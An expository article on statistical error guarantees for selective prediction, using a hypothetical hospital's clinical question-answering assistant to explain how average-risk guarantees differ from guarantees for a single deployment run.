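# Average risk guarantees and violations in single runs of sequential deployment decisions

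## One deployment, many possible runs: the basic setting

An organisation that deploys an AI model can seldom rule out errors, but it can choose which outputs to release. This is called selective prediction. The system usually gives each output a confidence score, releases the output if the score is high enough, and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person or another system. The operator then wants an assurance about the released outputs, for instance that at most 5% of them contain an error. Some assurances concern the error rate averaged over all the ways a deployment might have gone, and others concern the one deployment the operator actually has. The average can be below 5% even when the error rate in most individual deployments is above 5%.

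The option to abstain was already some sixty years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to modern image classifiers. They paired a classifier with a second function that compares a confidence score with a threshold and returns either "answer" or "don't know". Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, their method could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while still answering almost 60% of the images. (An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the model's top five guesses.)

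### The hospital and its contract

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a regional hospital that hosts its own question-and-answer assistant for clinical use. The model is a version of Med42-8B, a medical language model, that the hospital has trained further on cases from its own records and updates every week. A rule-based program, the verifier, checks answers for wrong dosages, contraindications and faulty guideline citations. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of all released answers to be flagged by the verifier. This cap applies continuously to the hospital's own stream of answers. Data rules prevent the hospital from pooling its results with those of other hospitals, and a good quarterly average would not excuse a cluster of errors in the first week.

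In this setting, an "error" is an answer that the verifier flags, so a harm that the rules do not cover does not count.

The hospital is hypothetical, but broadly similar assistants exist. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one that runs on the premises of a European university hospital. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 staff used it for 14,910 conversations over five months, or about a hundred a day. Users volunteered less feedback once the tool had become routine, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

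One round of the hypothetical deployment goes as follows.

1. A clinician asks a question and the model drafts an answer.
2. The system gives the draft a confidence score. In their benchmark experiments Khosravi and Huo had the model answer each question five times and based the score on how many of the five agreed.
3. The system compares the score with the current threshold, then releases the draft or abstains.
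4. The verifier checks the draft and marks it as a pass or an error.
5. The system may use that verdict to adjust the threshold, the scoring rule or the model before the next question.

(Khosravi and Huo number their scores the other way round, so that a low score means high confidence. Nothing depends on this.)

The hospital must decide whether to release an answer before it has the verdict. If the verdict came first, it could block every flagged answer. The setting therefore fits best where checking is slow or expensive, or needs information that arrives later. Examples are human review and the use of a second language model as judge. The judge model took about three seconds per answer when Khosravi and Huo tried it. Their standard procedure also sends withheld drafts to the verifier. Those verdicts do not count towards the 5%, but they show whether a looser threshold would have been safe.

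### Runs, rates and symbols

A run, or replication, is one complete trajectory of a deployment. It includes the data the hospital started from and the sequence of questions, drafts, release decisions and verdicts that followed. The target, α, is the highest error rate allowed, here 0.05.

Number the questions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let A_t equal 1 if the system releases its answer to question t, and 0 if it abstains. Let L_t equal 1 if the verifier marks that answer as an error, and 0 if the answer passes. After T questions the number of released answers is

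N_T = A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T

and the running error rate is

R_T = (A_1·L_1 + A_2·L_2 + … + A_T·L_T) / max(N_T, 1).

The product A_t·L_t equals 1 only when the answer to question t was released and wrong, so R_T is the number of wrong answers released through question T divided by the number of answers released. The hospital complies after question T if R_T ≤ α.

Suppose the assistant has released 41 answers and the verifier has flagged 3 of them, so the running error rate is 7.3%. Abstaining does not lower this rate, because it changes neither the number of errors nor the number of releases. Only correct releases lower it, and it takes 19 in a row to get back to 5% (3 errors in 60 releases).

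The max in the formula handles runs in which the system releases nothing, known as refusals. It makes the rate zero instead of zero divided by zero, so a system that never releases anything complies perfectly. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on abstaining in ambiguous cases, adopts the same convention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which concerns scientific reasoning, instead leaves the error rate undefined unless at least one answer has gone out. The choice affects averages, as the table of runs below shows.

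R_T measures selective risk within one run, since it counts only released answers. Dividing the same errors by all questions gives a lower rate. If the hospital receives 1,000 questions, releases 400 answers and finds 30 errors among them, errors make up 3% of all questions but 7.5% of released answers, and the contract concerns the second rate. Keeping errors per question below a target does not guarantee that errors per released answer stay below it. When Khosravi and Huo adapted a method designed for errors per question to simulated data with a 10% target, errors per question came to 4.2% and errors per released answer to 14.7%.

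Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, treat both quantities as legitimate aims. Errors per question suit an operator who has a fixed limit on total harm and can tolerate rather risky releases if there are few of them, while errors per release suit one who wants to release only low-risk cases. They suggest the second measure for AI-drafted radiology reports, where a clinician acts on whatever the system releases.

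The threshold has to come from somewhere, and it usually comes from a calibration set: labelled cases, here past questions with drafts and verdicts, on which the hospital can see what error rate each candidate threshold would have produced. Some methods choose the threshold once, before deployment, and others go on adjusting it. Either way, luck enters at this point. Khosravi and Huo repeated one of their experiments, on science exam questions with a 10% target, using eleven different random divisions of the data into calibration and evaluation cases. The method, the model and the target stayed the same, yet the share of answers released ranged from about 20% to 75%, depending on the division. (The final error rate stayed between 7.0% and 8.5%.)

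### Ten runs, read two ways

Suppose the hospital could repeat the same period ten times, each time with a fresh calibration set and 1,000 fresh questions. These figures are invented.

| Run | Answers released | Errors among them | Error rate at the end | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 31 | 6.2% | yes |
| 2 | 400 | 22 | 5.5% | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | no |
| 4 | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | yes |
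| 5 | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | no |
| 6 | 500 | 29 | 5.8% | yes |
| 7 | 400 | 26 | 6.5% | yes |
| 8 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | no |
| 9 | 500 | 28 | 5.6% | yes |
| 10 | 500 | 32 | 6.4% | yes |

The mean of the column of error rates is 4.46%. This estimates the expected risk, which is the error rate averaged over all the runs that could have occurred. The estimate is below the target, so the system shows mean compliance.

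Individually, seven of the ten runs are above 5%. These are violating runs, and their share, 70%, estimates the violation probability.

Both readings are correct, but one is about the average error rate over runs and the other is about how likely this run is to exceed the target. A hospital that signs a contract about its own stream needs to know the second, which the 4.46% does not measure.

The average depends on whether refusals count and whether answers are pooled across runs. Run 3 is a refusal and counts as zero. The mean of the other nine runs is 4.96%, barely compliant. Pooling the answers from all the runs gives 210 errors in 3,850 releases, or 5.45%, which is above the target. The pooled figure weights each answer equally, whereas the column mean weights each run equally, however little it released. Bai and Jin define their measure as the expected value of a ratio like R_T, which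 corresponds to the column mean. Geifman and El-Yaniv use expected errors divided by expected coverage, which corresponds to the pooled figure. According to Bai and Jin, the two measures approach each other as a batch of cases grows large. They differ in the table because the runs with few errors also released few answers.

The number of violating runs also depends on how a violation is defined. In the table, a run violates the target if its final error rate exceeds it, with no margin allowed. Applying the target throughout the run is much stricter. If one of the four errors in run 5 fell among its first ten releases, the run's error rate was at least 10% at that point, although it finished at 1.6%. Taken literally, a continuous 5% cap forbids any error in the first nineteen releases. Experimenters therefore often ignore an initial stretch of releases or allow a margin above the target that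 shrinks as releases accumulate. A violation count is hard to interpret unless they report which rule they used.

### Who can repeat a run

Experimenters can run the whole procedure again after reshuffling the data or changing the seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), the main measure is the share of trials in which the error rate on test data stayed at or below the target, which would be 30% for the ten runs above. *StreamLTT* (2026) repeats each configuration 2,000 times and counts how often at least one policy that the method had certified as safe exceeded its risk target. An observed failure share of 10% over 2,000 repetitions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 14 points for seven violations in ten runs.

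Repeating a run takes longer with a live language model, so researchers sometimes reuse recorded answers. Khosravi and Huo had Med42-8B answer 4,000 questions from a Spanish health licensing exam and updated the model after every hundred, which took about 30 hours. They then created twenty runs of 20,000 questions each by replaying the recorded answers in five shuffled passes, with a different seed for each run. Shuffling changes the order of the questions and therefore how an adjustable threshold moves during the run, but it does not retrain the model or add new questions. A rule that released every answer would finish all twenty runs with exactly the same error rate. These runs probably differ from one another less than real deployments would.

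The hospital gets one run. It can reshuffle its own logs, but it cannot find out how the assistant would have behaved after different weekly updates, or with patients who went elsewhere. The other nine rows of the table are hypothetical for the hospital, and any statement about them depends on an assumption about what a repetition would hold fixed and what it would redraw. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, argues that for adaptive systems this assumption has to be stated. One scheme reruns everything, including the adjustments to the policy and the rule for stopping. Another takes part of the history as given and redraws only the rest. The two can give very different answers. If the hospital's calibration cases happened to be unusually easy, it may have set a fixed threshold that was too loose. Nearly every run that redrew only the patients would then end above 5%, while runs that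 also redrew the calibration set would usually stay within 5%.

It is also hard to speak of a single error rate for the assistant when its threshold and model change. The chance that the next released answer is wrong depends on what has happened so far in the run. In one run, the system may have loosened its threshold after a lucky stretch, so that the chance is 8%, while in another run that started with the same model it is 3%. We therefore condition on the past. Let F_{t−1} be the record of all questions, answers, decisions and verdicts before question t. The relevant quantity is the probability of an error at question t given F_{t−1}. The growing record F_0, F_1, F_2, ... is called a filtration, which *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as the information available up to each time. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic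 Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, use the standard term "predictable" for a quantity determined by the past alone. A predictable threshold may respond to every earlier verdict, but not to the verdict on the answer it is about to release or withhold. Khosravi and Huo's deployment protocol requires this by keeping the model and the scoring rule fixed until the verdict is in and allowing updates only between rounds.

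## What each guarantee averages over

The hospital's error rate depends on which cases happened to be in its calibration set, which questions arrive after launch, and when someone checks the figures. A guarantee stated as "5%" can average over the calibration set and the questions together, apply to a single calibration set, average over time within one run, or hold at every moment of a run.

Let λ be the release threshold, where a larger λ is stricter. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the true risk R(λ) as the expected loss on a fresh case with λ held fixed. The hospital uses n calibration cases to choose a threshold λ̂, so λ̂ is random, which makes R(λ̂) random too.

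### Expected risk: an average over calibration sets and cases

The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) calls this guarantee marginal coverage, which means that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. It holds for any model, because a poor model gets larger sets. It requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely.

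Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to other kinds of error. Let ℓ_i(λ) be the loss on case i at threshold λ, with a maximum of B. For the hospital, ℓ_i(λ) is 1 if the system would release draft i and the draft is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. The method picks the least strict λ for which

(ℓ_1(λ) + … + ℓ_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and the guarantee is

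E[ℓ_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α.

The rule adds the extra B to count the next case as if it will go as badly as possible. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, the rule allows 49 released errors.

The proof compares λ̂ with a hypothetical threshold λ′, chosen using the next case as well, so that the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The extra B makes λ̂ at least as strict as λ′. If the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, the expected loss at λ̂ is therefore also at most α.

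The expectation averages over both the calibration set and the next case. Before collecting any data, the hospital can conclude that the next question will lead to a released error with probability at most 5%, but it cannot conclude this about the particular threshold it ends up with. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) report a 48% chance of drawing a calibration set whose true error rate is above target, for conformal prediction with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target. Risk also varied between calibration sets in the original experiments. On images of gut polyps with a 10% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a mean risk of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so a split one standard deviation above the mean had a risk of about 11%. (Part of that spread comes from the test images, not calibration.)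 The conformal risk control theorem bounds only an expectation, although Khosravi and Huo list the method among those with a high-probability guarantee.

The hospital faces a further difficulty because its contract concerns errors per released answer, a rate that can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If 20 released answers include one error and a stricter threshold removes five of the correct ones, the rate rises from 5% to 6.7%. Because the rate can rise, the proof fails at its last step. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) handles this case with a loss of 1 for a released error, 0 for a released correct answer and α for an abstention. The mean of this loss is at or below α exactly when the error rate among released answers is. The mean can exceed α by at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves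 in the ranking of confidence scores when one case is dropped from the data. If K averages 3, that is about 0.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets.

### High probability for the calibration set in hand

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, ask for something else:

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

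Here the probability covers only the draw of the calibration set, and R is already an average over future cases. The user chooses δ, and the paper suggests 10% as a typical value. The guarantee assumes that calibration and future cases are independent draws from one population and, as before, that a stricter threshold never raises the loss.

The method of Bates and colleagues computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then picks the least strict threshold at which the bound is below α and stays below α at all stricter thresholds. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires a calibration error rate below α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 calibration questions, a 5% target and δ = 10%, that allows 16 errors. For losses that are either 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial bound, which allows 40 errors, compared with 49 under conformal risk control.

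The hospital can conclude that at least 90% of the calibration sets it could have drawn lead to a threshold with a true risk of 5% or less. It cannot tell from its calibration set whether its own threshold has a higher risk, and the guarantee does not limit how far above 5% that risk could be. The guarantee also stops applying once the questions come from a different population.

For errors per released answer, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, dropped the requirement that the loss move in one direction. They treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

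1. For each threshold λ_j, the null hypothesis is that its risk is above α.
2. The calibration answers that λ_j would have released give a p-value, the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were as high as α.
3. A multiple-testing rule rejects some of these hypotheses and keeps the chance of even one wrong rejection at or below δ.
4. The operator may use any threshold whose hypothesis the rule rejected. If there is none, the system abstains.

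The simplest multiple-testing rule, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Suppose a threshold would have released 1,000 calibration answers. Tested alone, it passes with up to 40 errors, but as one of fifteen candidates it passes with at most 33. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the full δ for each test by going through the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strict to loose, and stopping at the first failure.

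Operators should expect that violations may occur as often as δ allows. In an image-classification experiment with two error targets and δ = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that one version of their procedure violated the targets in 10% of random splits.

### Adaptive conformal inference: an average over time

The guarantees so far need future cases to resemble the calibration cases. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without that assumption. Their method, ACI, outputs a prediction set at each round and then learns the true answer. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The method keeps a working error level α_t, where a smaller α_t gives a larger and safer set, and updates it by

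α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With a 5% target and the step size they used, γ = 0.005, one error lowers α_t by 0.00475 and one success raises it by 0.00025, so it takes nineteen successes to offset one error.

The guarantee follows in three steps.

α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ because each step is smaller than γ and α_t moves back whenever it leaves the range from 0 to 1. When α_t is below 0, the method outputs the set of all possible answers, which cannot miss, so α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the method outputs an empty set, which always misses, so α_t falls.

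**The updates add up.** Summing them from round 1 to round T cancels every intermediate value:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(Tα − (err_1 + … + err_T)).

**Rearranging gives the average error.**

(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the right-hand side is at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT) in absolute value.

The bound averages over time rather than over runs. Its proof uses no probability, and it holds on every run, for every T and any sequence of data, including one that an adversary picks.

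With γ = 0.005 and α_1 = 0.05, the bound is 191/T, or about 19 percentage points at T = 1,000 and 0.2 points at T = 100,000. Most of the deviation it allows is below the target, because the same identity limits the excess above the target to (α_1 + γ)/(γT), which is 11/T here, or 1.1 points at T = 1,000. An excess of the full 19 points would be possible only if the method started at α_1 = 0.95.

Even so, errors can cluster badly. The first eleven outputs may all be wrong before α_t drops below zero. Later clusters can be longer, because successes raise α_t. A run of 3,800 successes raises it from 0.05 to 1, and 200 consecutive errors then bring it back to 0.05. The error rate over those 4,000 rounds is exactly 5%, and the pattern can repeat indefinitely. For the hospital, 200 wrong answers in a row would be a serious incident, yet they comply with the bound. *Unifying Different Theories of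 Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls ACI's guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream.

Real data need not behave like this. Gibbs and Candès predicted stock-market volatility with a 10% error target and tracked coverage over moving two-year windows. For the four stocks they plotted, ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if errors were independent and occurred at a 10% rate, while the coverage of a method with a fixed level drifted far from the target. They chose these four from twelve because the fixed method failed on them, but they report that ACI did well on all twelve.

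Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, raise a different objection, which they call severity-blindness. The method makes the same update after a near miss as after a catastrophe, so a few severe failures can do damage before it adapts. Their variant makes a larger update after a more severe error.

### At one time, or at every time

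Suppose the hospital reviews its running error rate R_T. A guarantee at one fixed time has the form

for each T: P(R_T ≤ α + s_T) ≥ 1 − δ,

and a path-wise guarantee has the form

P(R_T ≤ α + s_T for every T) ≥ 1 − δ.

The slack s_T shrinks as the system releases more answers. In both formulas, the probability is over the whole run, including the calibration set, the questions and the system's own adjustments. The first formula allows the bound to fail in up to a share δ of runs at each T, and the runs that fail can differ from one T to another. Under the second, the runs in which the bound ever fails make up at most a share δ of all runs.

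The first guarantee lets the hospital rely on one review whose date it fixed in advance, while the second lets it check the figures at any time, including a time chosen because they look bad. Some methods offer a weaker fixed-time guarantee on the expected error at each step. Khosravi and Huo call this marginal-time validity and argue that it suits the hospital poorly, because the hospital's contract covers one stream, not a population of hospitals.

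Path-wise guarantees usually rest on Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a running measure of evidence ever becomes large. In Khosravi and Huo's theorem, the slack shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers, so abstaining does not reduce it. ACI's bound holds at every T on every run, so their statement that long-run methods such as ACI provide no path-wise control is too strong if read literally. But ACI's bound applies to errors over all rounds, and it requires a safe output for the rounds when α_t is negative.

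### True risk, realised errors and released answers

Two guarantees of the same form can limit different quantities. For example, one may limit the true risk of the current threshold, which applies to future answers, while another limits the running error rate, which covers the answers already released.

If the true risk is 4.5% and the hospital releases 100 answers, it has about a 29% chance of seeing six or more errors, which would put the running rate above 5% even though nothing is wrong with the threshold. The running rate can also stay below 5% after the true risk has risen above it. If 10,000 releases have produced 300 errors, a rate of 3%, and a model update then raises the true risk to 8%, on average another 6,700 answers go out before the running rate passes 5%. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks both the cumulative rate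 and the chance of an error at the current step, given the past.

The path-wise guarantee of Hultberg and colleagues says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold's true risk is at most α at every size n as the calibration set grows. Corrections designed for one fixed size do not achieve this, because under mild conditions their true risk exceeds α at infinitely many sizes. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 5% target and δ = 10%, the path-wise formula allows 26 errors, compared with 31 for the fixed-size formula they compare it with. With fewer than 111 cases, the path-wise formula certifies no informative threshold. Because the guarantee covers true risk, an operator still needs to allow some slack when drawing conclusions about realised errors.

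Guarantees also differ in whether they limit errors per question or per released answer. ACI limits errors per question, so the error rate can be higher among the outputs an operator actually uses. Humbert and colleagues give the example of a two-class classifier whose user acts only when the prediction set contains a single class. A set with both classes cannot be wrong, so every error falls on the single-class sets. If those make up 40% of the rounds, an overall error rate of 5% means 12.5% among the cases the user acts on. Their method, OnlineSCI, updates its threshold only at the selected rounds and has a path-wise bound on the error rate among them for any sequence of data.

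### Which guarantee implies which

The table compares the five guarantees for errors per released answer, with α = 5% and δ = 10%. "Expected risk" and "calibration set in hand" refer to the current threshold. The fixed-time and path-wise guarantees have the same shrinking slack.

| If this holds | does this follow? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Any of the other four | No | 60% of calibration sets give a threshold with 8% risk and 40% give one with no risk. The mean is 4.8%, but most runs settle at 8%. |
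| Calibration set in hand | Expected risk | No | 90% of calibration sets give 5% risk and 10% give 20%. The mean is 6.5%. |
| Calibration set in hand | Long-run average | No | The runs with 20% risk stay at 20%. |
| Calibration set in hand | Fixed time, path-wise | Not at the same δ | A tenth of runs have a bad threshold, and chance errors push some of the others over the limit. |
| Long-run average | Expected risk, calibration set in hand | No | 3,800 correct answers followed by 200 wrong ones, repeated, average 5%. The risk during the wrong ones is 100%. |
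| Long-run average | Fixed time, path-wise | No | Every run gets half of its first 1,000 releases wrong and only later settles at 5%. |
| Fixed time | Path-wise | No | At each of ten reviews a different tenth of runs is over the limit, so every run is over it once. |
| Fixed time | Expected risk, long-run average | No | The same tenth of runs stays at 20% for good, and the mean is 6.5%. |
| Fixed time | Calibration set in hand | No | A good record of 3% hides a current threshold with 8% risk. |
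| Path-wise | Fixed time | Yes | Any single time is one of all the times. |
| Path-wise | Long-run average | In 90% of runs, if releases continue | The remaining tenth may stay at 20%. |
| Path-wise | Expected risk | No | 90% of runs at 5% and 10% at 20% have a mean of 6.5%. |
| Path-wise | Calibration set in hand | No | The running rate is still at 3% when an update raises the risk to 8%. |

Path-wise validity implies fixed-time validity, and this is the only implication among the guarantees that holds without qualification. A path-wise guarantee does not imply the guarantee on the mean, because it allows any error rate in the tenth of runs it does not cover. An operator who needs both can require that 99% of runs stay at or below 4%, which keeps the mean below 5% even if every answer in the remaining 1% of runs is wrong.

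### False discovery rate and exceedance

Statisticians met the same problem in multiple testing. A laboratory that tests thousands of genes for a link to a disease will report some links that do not exist. The false discovery proportion is the number of false discoveries divided by the number of discoveries, or zero if there are none. This proportion has the same form as the hospital's running error rate, with discoveries in place of released answers. The false discovery rate is the mean of this proportion over repetitions of the study. Bai and Jin generalised the false discovery rate to build their measure of errors per released answer.

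Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means E[FDP] ≤ 5%, where FDP is the proportion of discoveries in one study that are false. Controlling exceedance means P(FDP > 5%) ≤ δ. Suppose each study has 20 discoveries. If half of the studies have two false discoveries and the rest have none, the false discovery rate is 5% and the exceedance probability is 50%. If instead one study in twenty has only false discoveries and the others have none, the false discovery rate and the exceedance probability are both 5%.

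Markov's inequality uses the mean to bound the probability of exceedance, P(FDP > c) ≤ E[FDP]/c, but the bound is weak. If the false discovery rate is 5%, the probability that a study's FDP exceeds 10% is at most one half. For exceeding 5%, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. For the inequality to guarantee that the FDP exceeds 5% with probability at most 10%, the laboratory would have to control the false discovery rate at 0.5%. Conversely, if the FDP exceeds 5% with probability 10%, the false discovery rate can be as high as 14.5%. This happens when nine studies in ten have an FDP of exactly 5% and every discovery in the tenth is false.

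## How the mean can comply while most runs exceed the target

Suppose that nine out of ten runs of the hospital's assistant finish with an error rate of 5.5%, and that the system releases nothing in the tenth. A run with no releases counts as 0%, so the mean error rate is 4.95%. The system therefore meets its 5% target on average even though 90% of its runs exceed it.

To see how far this can go, treat the final error rate of each run as a single number, R, and ask which collections of numbers a bound on the mean rules out. (Some runs exceed the target along the way and recover before the end. Counting those as well would only add violations.)

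### What a bound on the mean rules out

Let p be the share of runs that finish at α + ε or higher. Error rates cannot be negative, so even if all the other runs were free of errors, the mean would be at least p(α + ε). If the mean is at most α, then p(α + ε) ≤ α, or

P(R ≥ α + ε) ≤ α / (α + ε).

This is Markov's inequality, which the previous section applied to false discoveries. With a 5% target, at most 91% of runs can reach 5.5%, at most 50% can reach 10%, and at most 10% can reach 50%. The limit is therefore much weaker for small excesses than for large ones. If the hospital knows only that the mean complies, it can rule out that a quarter of its possible runs get 25% of their answers wrong, but it can't rule out that nine in ten finish at 5.5%.

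The share of runs at or above a given error rate can reach these limits only if all the other runs have no errors. If every run has an error rate of at least m, the same argument applied to R − m gives the tighter limit (α − m) / (α + ε − m). If m is 4%, at most 67% of runs can have an error rate of 5.5% or more, and at most 17% can have one of 10% or more.

When the mean complies with the target, most runs can exceed the target only if the rates are skewed, with many runs slightly above the target and a few far enough below it to make up for them. If the rates are spread symmetrically around the mean, at most half of the runs exceed the target.

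### Refusing runs

Refusals produce this lopsided spread most easily, because a run that releases nothing counts as having zero error. If a share q of runs refuse, the others can average an error rate of up to α / (1 − q) while the overall mean still meets the target α. With a 5% target, that limit is 5.6% if a tenth of runs refuse and 10% if half do.

Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example from multiple testing in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*. In half of the trials, 20% of the discoveries are false, and in the other half the procedure makes no discoveries. The false discovery rate is exactly 10%, as intended, but they point out that the procedure does badly in every trial, because it makes too many false discoveries in one half and finds nothing in the other.

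A system can meet a risk target by refusing to answer, but a guarantee can rule this out. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) does this by adding a guaranteed minimum for the share of cases the system answers.

Refusals also affect violation counts. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 runs refuse and 60 of the other 100 exceed the target. The violation probability is 6% over all runs and 60% among runs that released anything. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) mostly uses all replications as the denominator, because its guarantee limits the probability of failure over all runs. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests its target on the share of violations among replications in which the method made a selection, and also reports the share among all replications. The first share can never be lower than the second. The 60% is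 more relevant to a hospital whose assistant is already releasing answers, because the hospital knows its run is not one of the 900 that refused.

### Luck in the calibration set

A method can also release answers in every run and still miss its target in about half of them, because each run starts from its own calibration set. For split conformal prediction, statisticians know exactly how the true error rate varies between calibration sets. The method uses calibration cases that were not part of the model's training data. Each case has a score, which is higher when the true answer fits the model's prediction worse. The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score is at or below a threshold. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the k-th smallest of their scores, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

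Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result in their textbook on conformal prediction. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the argument is short:

1. Replace each calibration score by the share of the whole population that has a lower score. Whatever the model, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. The replacement preserves the order of the scores, so the threshold turns into the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
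3. This number is also the coverage of the threshold, meaning the share of future cases whose prediction set contains the true answer.
4. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, k is 90 and the coverage has a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is exactly 90%, so the expected risk is exactly 10%. The coverage falls below 90%, and the threshold's true error rate is above 10%, when at least 90 of the 99 uniform numbers are below 0.9. This happens for 46% of calibration sets.

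A larger calibration set makes the misses smaller but barely changes the share of calibration sets that miss the target. With n calibration cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)), which is 3 percentage points for 99 cases and 0.3 points for 9,999. Even with 9,999 cases, 49.6% of calibration sets miss the target. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) also puts the share at about half for large calibration sets.

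With a small calibration set, the error rate in a single deployment can be far above the target. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe a single deployment's true error rate as one draw from a Beta distribution. With 30 calibration cases and a 10% target, the probability that this rate exceeds 15% is about 0.15, and the probability that it exceeds 20% is about 0.04. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces the result to tolerance regions, which statisticians have studied since the 1940s.

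The hospital can use the same law for errors per question. It scores each wrong draft by its confidence and gives every correct draft a score below all of these. The released errors are then the drafts that score above the release threshold. With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, about 48% of calibration sets give a threshold that lets through errors on more than 5% of questions. This assumes that confidence scores do not tie and that well over 5% of all drafts are wrong. Errors per released answer follow no such universal law, because the number of releases also changes with the threshold.

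The Beta distribution of error rates is skewed in the opposite direction from the refusal example. It has a longer tail of bad calibration sets than of good ones, which keeps the share of runs above target just under half. But when some runs also refuse, variation between calibration sets can easily put most runs above target. If a tenth of runs refuse and the others have true error rates with a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the overall mean is 4.95% and roughly two thirds of all runs are above 5%.

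### Runs that release different numbers of answers

Suppose the assistant releases 100 answers with 6 errors in 80% of runs, and 1,000 answers with 30 errors in the other 20%. Ten runs in these proportions contain 2,800 released answers and 108 errors, so an operator who divides all errors by all releases would report an error rate of 3.9%, comfortably below the target. However, 80% of the runs violate the target, and the mean of the runs' own error rates is 5.4%.

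The two averages are related by

pooled rate = mean of the runs' rates + Cov(N, R) / E[N],

where N is the number of answers released in a run. The covariance is negative here because the busy runs have the lower error rates, and it takes 1.5 percentage points off the mean. It can also be positive, as in the table of ten runs in the first section.

Medical statisticians face the same choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. They can weight every participant equally, which corresponds to pooling, or weight every cluster equally. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* expresses the participant average as an average over clusters, weighted in proportion to their size. According to *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, the two averages can differ when cluster size is associated with outcomes, for example because large and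 small hospitals differ in staff experience. The consensus guidance in *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that investigators state which weighting they use. Operators of AI systems would do well to do the same, though neither weighting shows how many runs exceed the target.

### Shocks, drift and feedback

So far, the cases within a run have been independent once the threshold is set. In practice, something may affect all the cases in a run together. Suppose that in 80% of possible runs a new treatment guideline comes out shortly after launch and the assistant's error rate is 6%, while in the other 20% none does and the error rate is 1%. The mean error rate is 5%, but if the runs are long, 80% of them finish above it.

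More releases do not help. Write θ for the error probability in a particular run. If the run releases N answers, the variance of its final error rate is

Var(R) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)] / N.

The second term is ordinary chance and shrinks as N grows, while the first does not depend on N. In the guideline example, the first term corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and with 400 releases chance raises the total standard deviation to only 2.3 points. Across all possible runs, the outcomes of two answers from the same run have a correlation of only 0.008.

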